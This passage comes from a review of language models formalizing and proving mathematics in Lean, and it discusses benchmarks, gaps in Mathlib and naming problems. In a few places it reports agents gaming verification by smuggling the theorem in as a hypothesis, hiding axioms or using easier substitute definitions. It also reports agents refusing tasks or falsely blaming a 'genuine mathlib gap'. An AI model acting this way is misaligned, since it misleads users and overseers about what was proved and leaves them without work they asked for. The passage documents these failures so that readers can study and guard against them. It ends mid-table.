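Better search also helped modestly in the one direct comparison. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code with different search engines for Mathlib. The agent proved 39.3% of FATE-H with the paper's own engine and 36.0% with the next best. Both figures are far below the 96% from *M2F*, which shows how much a FATE score depends on the system around the model.

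*Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) reports much weaker results for translating the FATE statements rather than proving them. Its system produced well-formed Lean statements for 88% of FATE-M but only 31% of FATE-X, the highest FATE-X rate among the systems compared. Missing definitions can't explain all of the drop. The system failed on 69 FATE-X problems, and only 38 need new definitions, so at least 31 failures were on problems whose definitions Mathlib already had.

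### Testing knowledge, reasoning and proof separately

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) ask several questions about the same problem instead of sorting errors afterwards. Their benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 subjects, 298 of them with Lean statements. One problem is to prove a formula for the expected time a random walk takes to reach either of two barriers. The direct-answer version asks only for the formula, and a multiple-choice version asks which of five results, including the optional stopping theorem, would be most useful.

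If a model picks the right theorem and finds the right formula but can't prove the result in Lean, the problem is probably in the formal part. If it can't find the formula either, a better library is unlikely to be enough.

Most general-purpose models fit the first pattern. GPT-5.4 got 82.9% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.2% of the direct-answer questions right, but proved only 10.6% of the theorems in Lean. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75.0%, 66.7% and 5.3%. Goedel-Prover-SFT, a specialized Lean proof model, also proved 10.6% of the theorems but got only 4.9% of the direct-answer questions right.

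These gaps probably exaggerate the formal part of the difficulty. Calculus accounts for 25 of the 81 problems that have a direct-answer version but only 26 of the full 321, so the averages cover different mixtures of problems. A direct answer also needs no proof, so a model can reach the right formula by a bad argument. FATE's experts read the whole informal proof, which is a stricter test.

The Lean scores may also count some failures caused only by library gaps. The scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests they were calculated over 320 problems rather than the 298 that have Lean statements. If the problems without Lean statements were counted as failures, then about 22 of GPT-5.4's 286 failures (8%) reflect only what Mathlib couldn't express.

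Yuan and colleagues also read the failed proofs and found four common patterns, but they don't count how often each occurs. Some proofs skip a case or prove something weaker than the theorem. Some use a tactic that can't work, such as one for linear arithmetic when the goal is about divisibility. Some repeat the same step without making progress. Others call lemmas that don't exist, which is the only pattern clearly related to the library.

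An experiment with coding agents gives a rough idea of how many failures library access can repair. Codex, running GPT-5.4, could search Mathlib, inspect files and respond to Lean's errors. It proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove without those tools, which is 7% or 8% of the model's failures. This figure overstates the library's contribution, because the error messages also helped. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's chained together three or more intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues think that the agents do best when the main idea is already within reach. The results from *h1* suggest that newer models with larger budgets can do much more.

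Experiments with hints, however, suggest that some models fail partly because of reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues told two DeepSeek models which theorem or strategy to use, the models proved more theorems in Lean, so part of their difficulty had been choosing an approach, which is a reasoning task. The same hints made two Goedel provers much worse, perhaps because those models rely on patterns from formal proofs and the English text interfered.

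The last part of the benchmark tests robustness with 30 problems that experts rewrote to look different but need the same mathematics. Of 14 systems, 11 proved more problems only in the original form than only in the rewritten form, and the other three showed no difference. The numbers are tiny, however. Goedel-Prover-V2 showed the clearest difference, proving six problems only in the original form and none only in the rewritten form. Several other systems proved four only in the original form and two only in the rewritten form, which could easily be chance.

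Rewriting a problem can also change what it needs from the library. For example, one original problem is to prove that all weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle, and the rewritten version is about the smallest convex set containing those points. The two are mathematically the same, but stating the first takes little more than arithmetic, while stating the second takes either Mathlib's convex hull or a definition written by hand. If a model fails on the second version, the cause might be the new wording or a lack of knowledge about how Mathlib handles convex hulls.

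A smaller test by the same team separates understanding a formal statement from knowing whether Lean will accept it. It uses "junk theorems", strange-looking Lean code that compiles because of conventions such as giving the first element of an empty list the value 0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained the trick almost every time, scoring 1.91 out of 2, but in only 4% of cases did it correctly predict that the code would compile. Every snippet was designed to mislead and all of them compiled, so a model that tends to doubt strange-looking code would score poorly. Still, the test shows that a model can understand what a piece of Lean means and be wrong about the rules that make it valid.

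### One mistake, several labels

The studies can't simply be added together, because they put the same mistake under different headings. Going by each study's definitions, some common mistakes would end up as follows:

| Mistake | The 150 Codex translations | Def_Wiki and Def_ArXiv | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a concept that the library lacks | Missing definition | Undefined item | Mathlib hallucination |
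| Guesses the wrong name for one it has | Failure to align definitions | Undefined item | Mathlib hallucination |
| Uses the right name with the wrong kind of argument | Wrong application of functions | Type mismatch | Mathlib hallucination or Lean proficiency |
| Writes a wrong import line | No label | Invalid import or undefined item | General capability |
| Chooses a real but unsuitable definition | Failure to align definitions | None, if the code is well formed | None, because the statement is given |

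The first two rows matter most for deciding whether to expand a library, because adding a definition can fix the mistake in the first row but not the one in the second. Only the Codex study counts the two separately.

Library and reasoning failures are hardest to separate in the last row. Isabelle can express "the greatest possible value" with `Max`, which gives the largest element of a finite set, or `Greatest`, which gives the largest thing with a given property. If x and y are positive integers with x + y = 10, then xy has only finitely many possible values, and `Max` works. If x and y are real numbers, xy has infinitely many possible values, and `Max` is the wrong choice even though the greatest value is still 25. A translator can know both names and still choose wrongly, because the choice depends on the problem. A person sorting errors would probably call this a failure to align definitions,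 but a mathematician would say the translator didn't notice that the set is infinite.

Choosing between Mathlib's integrals is the same kind of decision, but it involves harder mathematics. More definitions can make such choices more difficult because the translator has more candidates to tell apart.

Experiments that change one thing and rerun the test avoid some of this trouble. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the import lines, Isabelle accepted 11 more of the 46 definitions. Those 11 had clearly failed because their files hadn't imported material that the library already contained.

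## When the library lacks the definition or lemma

A theorem can't be stated formally if the library lacks a definition it needs, while a missing lemma only makes the proof longer. When Yuan and colleagues built MathAdv, they couldn't use some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry because Mathlib lacked both the specialized definitions and supporting results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which limits how fast balls in a curved space can grow.

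### Four ways around a missing definition

Suppose Mathlib had no definition of a prime number, and a translator had to formalize Euclid's theorem that there is a prime above every natural number. With the real Mathlib, the statement is

```lean
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

Without `Nat.Prime`, the translator could invent a name, use a nearby concept, assume what it needs, or write the definition itself. Lean reliably catches only the invented name:

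```lean
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.IsPrimeNumber p
-- rejected: unknown identifier
```

Models often invent lemma names. The prompt for *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, lists this first among three mistakes that cause most failures. Lean gives the same error whether the library lacks an object or has it under another name, so the translator can't tell from the error whether to search again or write the missing definition or lemma. For example, *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports that Lean rejected `Function.Continuous` and `Group.index`, although Mathlib has both concepts, as `Continuous` and `Subgroup.index`. In *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model trying to prove a standard fact about convex hulls used the lemma name `convexHull_eq_sInter` instead of the real one, `convexHull_eq_iInter`.

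Using a nearby concept is more dangerous. Most primes are odd, so a careless translator might write

```lean
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Odd p :=
  ⟨2 * n + 1, by omega, odd_two_mul_add_one n⟩
```

Lean accepts the statement and the proof, but the proof only shows that 2n + 1 is odd and greater than n. A bad substitute can make a statement false, and then failing to find a proof may reveal the error. Here the substitute makes the theorem easier to prove, so a complete proof makes the wrong statement more convincing.

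Real substitutions are harder to spot. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents formalize 26 textbooks. Some agents defined manifolds or schemes far too simply, and the mistake could spread to every statement that used the definition. To guard against this, the prompt for *AIProver* sensibly permits using the library's version of a property only if its definition matches the property the text describes.

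A translator can also assume the missing property as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem euclid (IsPrime : ℕ → Prop)
    (h : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsPrime p) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsPrime p := h n
```

`IsPrime` now stands for any property of natural numbers, and the hypothesis `h` is the theorem itself. Lean accepts this too, because the theorem follows from itself. Rammal and colleagues call this trick "hypothesis smuggling". It is easy to spot in a three-line example, but much harder when the hypothesis is one field of a large structure that the theorem takes as input.

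Declaring an axiom has a similar effect but is easier to detect, because Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other lemmas. The command doesn't check whether the axioms are true, and one false axiom can make every statement provable. Some of the textbook agents hid axioms deep in the code, so Rammal and colleagues built a graph of which declarations use which, which three language-model judges could follow when they graded a theorem.

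Axioms are easier to defend for missing lemmas than for missing definitions. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes Theo, a system used to formalize the main theorems of seven research papers. If a paper cites a result without proving it, Theo may declare the result as an axiom after checking that the axiom matches the source. Two papers needed no axioms beyond Lean's own, and the other five needed 11 in total. For example, the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture rests on three classical theorems about graphs. One of the 11 was a paper's own lemma, which Theo couldn't prove because it had found a counterexample to a step in the published argument. *MerLean* (2026), a system for papers on quantum computation, also uses axioms for results that Mathlib doesn't have yet.

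When an axiom cites a theorem, a reader can compare the two. A reader can't do this with an axiom that only declares a property called `IsPrime`, because the axiom doesn't determine which numbers are prime.

### Writing the definition

The remaining option is to define the object. This is the only one of the four that can produce a faithful translation of a statement about a missing concept, but Lean can't tell whether the definition is right. Here is a plausible attempt:

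```lean
def MyPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ MyPrime p
```

A definition of "prime" that requires only that p has no divisors except 1 and itself wrongly counts 1 as prime. Euclid's theorem is still true, with the usual proof, so the error causes no problems until someone tries to prove that every number has a unique factorization into primes. That proof fails because 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

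Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026), in *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, tested how often model-written definitions cause problems in later theorems. They picked eight theories that Mathlib mostly lacks, including Markov chain mixing times and Reed–Solomon codes, and had five recent models write the 9 to 20 definitions that each theory starts from. GPT-5.6 Sol then stated increasingly advanced theorems using those definitions and reported any definitions it had to rewrite or work around. When the models worked from the textbook's own wording, only 40% of the sets of definitions needed no rewriting or workarounds for any later theorem. Problems turned up in 6.4% of the basic properties and 12.8% of the research-level results, so definitions that worked for the basic properties could still fail in more advanced theorems.

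With clearer wording that spelled out the edge cases, 77.5% of the sets survived, including all 16 by Claude Fable 5.1. The team had adjusted this wording with hindsight, to suit the later theorems. Still, the result suggests that many of the bad definitions came from what the textbooks left unsaid.

An easy safeguard is to test a new definition on well-known facts. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime would immediately expose the flaw in `MyPrime`. Theo routinely writes general lemmas about each new definition and treats a failure to prove them as a warning. Pan and colleagues found that stating the basic properties can help even without proving them. A language-model judge that read only the definitions was 65% accurate at predicting which would survive, barely above the 62.5% it would have got by approving everything. When it also read the basic properties in Lean, its accuracy was 85%.

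The harm a bad definition does also depends on whether it appears in the theorem's statement or only in its proof. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had an agent prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by defining something conveniently. The agent wrote 62 definitions for the proof, and an expert reviewer found that only one was done properly. One of the others duplicated a Mathlib definition under a misleading name. The theorem still holds, because the statement was trustworthy and Lean checked the proof, but the definitions are of little use to anyone else. If the statement had used a bad definition, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem.

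Agents sometimes give up when the library lacks material they need. Rammal and colleagues report that their agents often refused tasks that needed a lot of new material, such as differential forms on manifolds. In the vanishing theorem project, the agent was so quick to blame a "genuine mathlib gap" that the prompts banned the phrase. Mathlib did lack some of what the proof needed, but the agent finished the proof anyway. An agent's claim that the library stopped it is therefore weak evidence that the library was the obstacle.

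### MathAtlas

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, May 2026) tested translators on mathematics that nobody had selected to suit Mathlib. The benchmark contains 52,052 items from 103 graduate textbooks: about 18,000 theorems, 10,000 definitions, 10,000 exercises, 10,000 proofs and 5,000 examples. A language model extracted the items, and annotators who checked a sample of 250 found 90.4% complete and correctly labeled.

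The benchmark also has a dependency graph with about 178,000 links. Most of them, about 161,000, connect an item to the definition of an object it mentions. For example, a proposition about Dedekind rings links to the definition of a Dedekind ring, which in turn links to the definitions it uses. An item's dependency depth is the length of its longest such chain. The average depth is 30 and the median 17, but depth varies widely by subject. Items from books on Lie algebras or quantum groups average about 50, compared with about 6 for set theory and logic.

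Patel and colleagues tested two general open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with several prompts. They also tested six specialized translators, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on theorems, exercises and examples, which they grouped as "statements". The models had to translate each item directly from its text but didn't have to prove anything. The more detailed prompts included instructions to write any background theory needed. The team couldn't test Aria, an agent that works through a statement's dependencies one by one, because its code wasn't public.

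A translation counted as correct if Lean accepted it and another language model, CriticLean, judged it faithful. On 200 hand-labeled translations, CriticLean agreed with the human annotators on 80% of definitions and 75% of statements. That is a lot of disagreement for scores as low as these. If CriticLean is wrong about a fifth of the definitions that Lean accepts, it misjudges nearly 6% of all the definitions, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The best results in the paper's tables are:

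| | Accepted by Lean | Faithful, among those accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions (gpt-oss-120b) | 28.5% | 58.5% | 16.7% |
| Statements (ReForm 8B) | 19.0% | 48.4% | 9.8% |
| About 700 deepest items (gpt-oss-120b) | 14.6% | 17.8% | 2.6% |

The abstract and the tables give overall figures of 16.7% for definitions and 9.8% for statements, but the running text gives 20.3% and 10.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 9.8% also doesn't quite match the other figures in its row, since 48.4% of 19.0% is 9.2%.

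The discrepancy between the tables and the text affects the result that matters most for library coverage. To find out which definitions Mathlib already had, Patel and colleagues retrieved ten candidates for each with LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, and had gpt-oss-120b pick a match or reject them all. The best model correctly formalized 27.9% of the definitions with a match and 16.8% of those without. The overall rate must lie between these two numbers, so the comparison is consistent with the 20.3% given in the text but not the 16.7% in the tables. The figures in the text imply that just under a third of the definitions had a match in Mathlib.

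### How much of the gap comes from coverage

The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that adding a definition to Mathlib raises the chance of a correct translation from 16.8% to 27.9%.

The comparison sorts definitions by whether Mathlib has the object being defined, which a translator doesn't strictly need. To define a Dedekind ring, for example, a translator needs rings and ideals, not an existing definition of one. Contributors build Mathlib from the bottom up, so if an object is there, its prerequisites usually are too. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore come from having the prerequisites rather than the object itself.

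Objects in Mathlib also tend to be more elementary, and elementary definitions are easier to translate whatever the library contains. The models have probably seen Mathlib in training too, as Patel and colleagues point out, so a model asked to define something already in Mathlib may reproduce the definition from its training data. Adding a definition to Mathlib after a model has been trained would not help that model in this way.

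Even if coverage caused the whole gap in success between covered and missing definitions, it would explain only a small part of the failures. About 72% of the tested definitions that Mathlib contained were still formalized incorrectly. If the missing definitions had succeeded as often as the covered ones, the overall success rate would have risen from 20.3% to 27.9%. A fairer test would compare covered and missing definitions of the same depth in the same subject, but Patel and colleagues report coverage and depth separately.

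Depth has the same problem. Correctness falls as depth rises, and the success rate is only 2.6% for the roughly 700 deepest items in the table, which come mostly from advanced subjects such as algebraic geometry and Lie theory. About 600 of these are statements and 100 are definitions. At its success rates for the whole benchmark, gpt-oss-120b would score 8% or 9% on that mixture, depending on the prompt, so it did less than a third as well on the deepest items. But depth doesn't measure how much is missing, because if Mathlib has the objects that a statement mentions, the translator can use their names and ignore the fifty layers of definitions underneath. Deep items are more likely to need something Mathlib lacks, but they are also harder to understand.

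On the deepest items, Lean accepted 14.6% of the model's translations, and CriticLean judged only 17.8% of those faithful. For the same mixture of statements and definitions, the normal rates would be about 18% to 23% accepted and 40% to 46% of those faithful. The faithful share therefore fell more than the acceptance rate, as one would expect if the model was using nearby concepts or writing bad definitions instead of inventing names. Misunderstanding the mathematics would produce the same pattern, though, and CriticLean may be less reliable on advanced material.

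The results from Pan and colleagues are better evidence on whether a translator can succeed when the library lacks a definition. Nearly all of their definitions were missing from Mathlib, but they chose theories whose prerequisites it had. Given the clearer wording, the best model wrote definitions that worked for every later theorem in all eight theories. A strong model can therefore supply one missing layer of definitions. MathAtlas tested much weaker models, often on items that may need several missing layers, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best translators can do now.

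### Missing lemmas

A small example from probability shows where the extra length in a proof comes from. The central moment of order p of a random variable X is the average of (X − m)ᵖ, where m is the mean of X. (The variance is the case p = 2.) If X and Y are equal except on an event of probability zero, they obviously have the same central moments. Mathlib had the definition, `centralMoment`, but not this fact, until its maintainers accepted the following lemma:

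```lean
lemma centralMoment_congr_ae {X Y : Ω → ℝ} (hXY : X =ᵐ[μ] Y) :
    centralMoment X p μ = centralMoment Y p μ
-- Mathlib's proof takes three lines
```

Proofs that need this fact can now use `centralMoment_congr_ae hXY`. Before, each one had to unfold the definition, replace one mean with the other and compare the two integrals.

The lemma comes from *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which calls such facts folklore lemmas. Mathematicians use them without comment, but a formal library may not contain them. The paper cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who found in a large Lean project that the interesting mathematics was comparatively easy to formalize, while the "technical obvious steps" took the longest.

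Three extra lines add little work, but some missing lemmas take pages to prove, and a language model has more chances to make a mistake in a long proof. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time gets twenty steps in a row right only 67% of the time. Real provers do better than this because Lean's error messages show which step failed, but the repairs still take time and money.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to look for missing lemmas before anyone needed them. They gave it the full text of 109 Mathlib files, one at a time, and asked for at least 100 lemmas that each file should have but didn't. The model then judged whether each lemma was mathematically true, ignoring its Lean syntax, and repaired the ones it judged true using up to ten rounds of error messages from Lean. The team discarded any lemma that Lean's general-purpose tactic `aesop` could prove immediately and had seven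 models try to prove the rest.

| Lemmas | Foundational | Applied | Abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 3,427 | 2,591 | 3,130 | 9,148 |
| Judged true | 2,447 | 1,726 | 1,977 | 6,150 |
| Accepted by Lean as statements | 1,887 | 1,219 | 1,211 | 4,317 |
| Not trivial | 1,809 | 1,139 | 1,080 | 4,028 |
| Proved by at least one model | 859 | 313 | 334 | 1,506 |

The foundational group includes real analysis and matrices, the applied group includes advanced probability and information theory, and the abstract group includes category theory and algebraic topology.

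The team checked 53 of the lemmas rejected in the judging step and found that 46% were valid. If that sample is typical, the step discarded nearly 1,400 valid lemmas.

Together, the models proved only 37% of these 4,028 "obvious" facts. The best single model, GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting, proved 19%. Each model had one attempt per fact and two chances to repair it, and couldn't search Mathlib. GPT-5.1's main weakness was calling lemmas that don't exist. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had been trained on Mathlib, rarely did that, but its success rate fell from 27% on the foundational lemmas to 8% on the abstract ones, where it struggled with the logic. Newer models would surely do better.

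Most of the unproved lemmas are probably true. Experts who could search Mathlib and use AI tools proved 107 of a sample of 138 (78%). Of the 31 they couldn't prove, 25 lacked a hypothesis, such as the condition that a function is integrable. The version of Euclid's theorem about `MyPrime` had the same kind of omission. It looked fine because it had the main idea, but it missed an edge case.

The whole process cost about $700, or 46 cents per proved lemma, not counting reviewers' time. The cost per missing lemma could be higher, because some of the 1,506 proved lemmas may already be in Mathlib in another form. The team checked for duplicates mainly by comparing text and running `aesop`. They also cleaned up six lemmas by hand and submitted them to Mathlib, whose maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant. The team didn't pursue the other two.

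Liu and colleagues also did not measure how much the new lemmas help. Measuring this would require giving a prover the extra lemmas and counting how many more theorems it proves, which they leave for future work.

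## When names and definitions are unfamiliar

A translation can fail even when Mathlib has everything it needs, because the translator uses a different name or form from Mathlib's. *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* shows two typical cases.

The first exercise asks for a proof that a continuous function f with period T has the same integral over every interval of length T. The model wrote `Function.Continuous f` instead of `Continuous f`. The guess was sensible, since Mathlib uses the `Function.` prefix for other properties of functions, such as `Function.Injective`.

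The second exercise is to prove that if H is a normal subgroup of a group G and its index is a prime p, then any subgroup K either lies inside H or satisfies both G = HK and |K : K ∩ H| = p. The index is the number of equal-sized pieces, called cosets, that H divides G into. The model wrote `Group.index H G`. In Mathlib the index belongs to the subgroup, so the name is `Subgroup.index`. It takes only H, because H's type already specifies G, and is usually written `H.index`.

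Correcting the name would not have saved the second translation. The model grouped the conclusion so that |K : K ∩ H| = p had to hold in both cases. That is false when K contains only the identity, because the index is then 1. The model also never said that p is prime. A faithful version is

```lean
theorem prime_index {G : Type*} [Group G] (H K : Subgroup G) [H.Normal]
    {p : ℕ} (hp : p.Prime) (hH : H.index = p) :
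    K ≤ H ∨ (H ⊔ K = ⊤ ∧ (H.subgroupOf K).index = p) := sorry
```

Here `H ⊔ K` is the smallest subgroup containing H and K, which equals HK because H is normal, and `⊤` is the whole of G. `H.subgroupOf K` is K ∩ H, viewed as a subgroup of K. A mathematician who knows the theorem well could still get stuck on any of these expressions.

The paper's system, CRAMF, adds relevant Mathlib definitions to the prompt. Once the model had the definition of `Subgroup.index`, it produced a statement that Lean accepted. But the statement expressed a different claim, that whenever n divides the size of a group, the group has a subgroup of index n. This is false, since the group of even permutations of four objects has 12 elements and no subgroup of index 2. The published repair of the first exercise also fixes the name but changes the theorem, by no longer assuming that f is periodic.

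### How Mathlib names things

A translator that can't search the library has to remember or guess the names in it. The Lean community's *Mathlib naming conventions* are meant to make guessing easier.

Names of types and properties start with a capital letter, as in `Subgroup` and `IsClosed`, while theorem names use lowercase words joined by underscores. A property loses its first capital inside a theorem name, so the theorem that a closed interval is a closed set is named `isClosed_Icc`. Lean is case-sensitive, so `isclosed_Icc` would fail.

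A theorem's name usually describes its conclusion and then, after the word "of", its hypotheses in order. For example, `lt_of_le_of_ne` derives a < b from a ≤ b and a ≠ b. The same rule gives one of Mathlib's names for the squeeze theorem, `tendsto_of_tendsto_of_tendsto_of_le_of_le`. A model has some chance of reconstructing this name if it has learned the rule, but very little if it has learned only the phrase "squeeze theorem".

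Mathlib's naming rules don't always determine the name. If a property is a noun, its name should begin with `Is`, as in `IsTopologicalRing`, but for an adjective the prefix is optional. Mathlib has `Continuous` and `Normal` but also `IsClosed`, so a translator has to know which adjectives take the prefix. According to the conventions, a + b − b = a could also reasonably be named either `add_sub_self` or `add_sub_cancel`. Mathlib's version for groups is `add_sub_cancel_right`, and `add_sub_cancel` is the name for a + (b − a) = b. For natural numbers, however, `Nat.add_sub_cancel` is the name for a + b − b = a.

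Mathlib almost always writes inequalities with < and ≤, but names may still contain "gt" or "ge" to show that the two sides have been swapped. For example, the theorem `not_le_of_gt` assumes a < b and concludes that b ≤ a is false.

The right theorem can be stated in a form that a proof can't use directly. Mathlib has two ways to write the product of two functions, `f * g` and `fun x ↦ f x * g x`. They mean the same thing, but some tactics can't apply a theorem about one to the other, so Mathlib has both `Continuous.mul` and `Continuous.fun_mul`.

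Sometimes the usual mathematical term has no direct counterpart in the library. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) includes the log of an agent that looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant` while translating an exercise. The agent's final statement instead used `p.natDegree ≠ 0` (the degree of p is not zero). This correctly expresses "not constant", but finding it takes some mathematical reasoning as well as a search.

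### Numbers and default values

The prompt for *AIProver* lists three common mistakes. The first is invented names, and the second is wrong types and coercions. A coercion converts an object from one type to another, such as a natural number to a real number. These conversions can change what a formula means, but textbooks rarely mention them.

Subtracting two natural numbers in Lean must give another natural number, so 0 − 1 is 0. This makes it possible to prove that some number is unchanged when you subtract 1 from it:

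```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

Division has the same problem. For natural numbers, Lean's documentation gives the examples 21 / 5 = 4 and 5 / 0 = 0. The formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n positive integers is still correct, because n(n + 1) is always even. But if a translator writes it as (n/2)(n + 1), then n = 3 gives 1 × 4 = 4 instead of 6.

The remedy is to choose the number type before doing the arithmetic. In a chat discussion, a member of the Lean community (2024) explained that `(a - b : ℤ)` converts a and b to integers and then subtracts. A translator who subtracts before converting still gets 0 for 0 − 1.

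Warnings can help with such mistakes. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype linter, a program that checks code for common problems. The prototype flags subtraction of natural numbers when no positivity assumption is available. Lean itself gives no error because the subtraction is legal.

Default values can also mislead an automatic judge. One of CRAMF's published successes is a statement about when the integral of 1/xᵖ up to infinity converges. It integrates from 0 to y and lets y grow, claiming convergence for p > 1 and divergence for p ≤ 1. When p = 1, the area between 0 and y is infinite, so Mathlib assigns the integral the value 0 for every y. This constant converges as y grows, so the claim of divergence is false in Lean. For p > 1, the area near 0 is also infinite, and the claim of convergence is true only because of the default value. The paper's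 check used one language model to translate the Lean back into English and another to compare the translation with the original. It passed the statement because the translation didn't mention the default value.

### Names that expire

A model can also correctly remember a name from its training data and still be wrong, because the data describe an older version of Mathlib. Baanen and colleagues, who help maintain the library, say that renaming, generalizing and reorganizing are very common, and that code written for one version may not compile with a later one. Lean also has a new release every month.

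Most of the changes are simple renames. When Mathlib contributors rename a theorem or definition, they keep the old name for several months and mark it as deprecated. Code that uses the old name still compiles, with a warning that gives the new one. In a 2024 Lean community chat, Kim Morrison suggested aiming to keep deprecated names for six months, but allowing earlier removal if the old name had appeared in a stable release and there was a good reason to drop it.

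A six-month grace period is short for a language model. Suppose a model's training data end in January and contributors rename a lemma in February. During the grace period, the model can update the name if it can read Lean's warnings. By September the old name may be gone, and the model has never seen the new one. Once the old name is gone, Lean gives the same "unknown identifier" error as for a name that never existed.

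Reusing a name for something else is worse. In the same discussion, Yury Kudryashov wanted to rename lemma A to B and then give the name A to a different lemma, A′. Jireh Loreaux replied that the deprecation system probably couldn't handle this and suggested renaming without a warning. `add_sub_cancel` changed in much this way. Until 2024 it referred to a + b − b = a, so a model trained on older data may use the name, which still exists, and get an unexpected lemma. In a proof, Lean will usually catch the mismatch, but the error will be about the mathematics rather than the name change.

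Some changes affect more than names. Mathlib used to have `OrderedCommMonoid`, a single assumption combining a commutative operation with a compatible order. A translator now has to write three assumptions:

```lean
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The change cut the time Lean spends automatically finding such structures by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. It was not meant to make the mathematics clearer. Maintainers can have good reasons for changes that make old examples less useful to translators.

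The largest break was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are different languages. Volunteers ported around a million lines of Mathlib over ten months, finishing in 2023, and the naming rules changed. Lean 3 names were entirely lowercase, so the `sylow p G` of the original ProofNet reference is now `Sylow p G`. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from that year, answered in Lean 3 syntax when asked for a Lean 4 proof of the formula for the sum of the first n integers. The paper suggests that models had seen much more Lean 3 than Lean 4. That explanation is plausible, but the imbalance should matter less each year.

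Benchmarks also go out of date. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a reference statement that no longer compiles because it uses `Complex.abs z` for the absolute value of a complex number, which is now written `‖z‖`. The paper calls the old name deprecated, but a deprecated name would still compile, so Mathlib had presumably removed it by then. In the same project, 20% of 70,832 deliberately altered statements failed to compile. In one place the paper attributes most of these failures to version changes, but elsewhere it also lists duplicate definitions as a main cause, and it gives no separate counts. The `Complex.abs` example still shows that type-check rates depend on the library version, so comparing rates from different papers can be misleading.

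Searching the library helps only if the search engine covers the right version. The agent's prompt in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) includes a warning that search results may not match the installed library and an instruction to test them in Lean. None of these sources measures the share of translation failures caused by outdated names.

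### Proofs with scrambled names

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests how much models rely on familiar names by scrambling the names in the Natural Number Game, a teaching game in which players build up arithmetic in Lean from basic axioms. One early goal is to prove that a + b = b + a. The test has 68 problems, which also cover multiplication, powers and inequalities.

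Li made six versions, with noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The program replaced each character of a name with probability λ^2.5, where λ is the noise level, and also inserted and deleted some characters. At level 0.2 it replaced 1.8% of characters, so many names stayed readable. At level 0.6 it replaced about 28%. At level 1 it replaced all of them, so a name like `add_comm` became a random string, but the definitions and theorems kept the same logical structure.

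Five models tried each problem five times at each level. The prompt contained all the definitions, the theorems from earlier problems and a list of permitted tactics. Models could not use Mathlib or see Lean's error messages.

All five took significantly longer as the names changed. Accuracy differed significantly between noise levels for only two of them:

| Model | p-value for accuracy | Significant at 0.05? |
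|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | No |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | No |

A p-value here is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the noise level had no effect. The data suggest that scrambling didn't ruin the accuracy of the last three models, which all reason at length before answering. Li's conclusion that their accuracy stayed the same is too strong, because with only five runs per level the test could easily miss a small drop, and GPT-5's result is close to the usual threshold.

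Li attributes the extra time to working out an unfamiliar theory. Some of it may instead come from handling more tokens, the chunks in which language models read and write text. A random string generally takes more tokens than an English word, so a model has more to read and write even if the reasoning is identical.

The models might also have recognized the natural numbers from their structure. Li found no model that explicitly translated the scrambled terms back or mentioned the standard axioms, but a model could have recognized the numbers without showing it in its answer. Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than completely random ones, perhaps because half-readable names are misleading.

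This experiment removed one of the main difficulties of using Mathlib, which is remembering names, because the prompt included every name a model could need. The model also had the lemmas from earlier problems, so it didn't have to prove basic facts about addition again each time.

### Tao's definitions and Mathlib's

In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the definitions as well as the names. They took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*. Tao defines many standard objects from scratch instead of using Mathlib's versions, because he is teaching the subject from the beginning. The team paired each exercise with a short file containing the definitions needed to state it, then wrote an equivalent exercise using Mathlib's definitions.

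Specialized provers had 128 attempts at each version, while general models had eight:

| Model | Attempts | Solved with Tao's definitions | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
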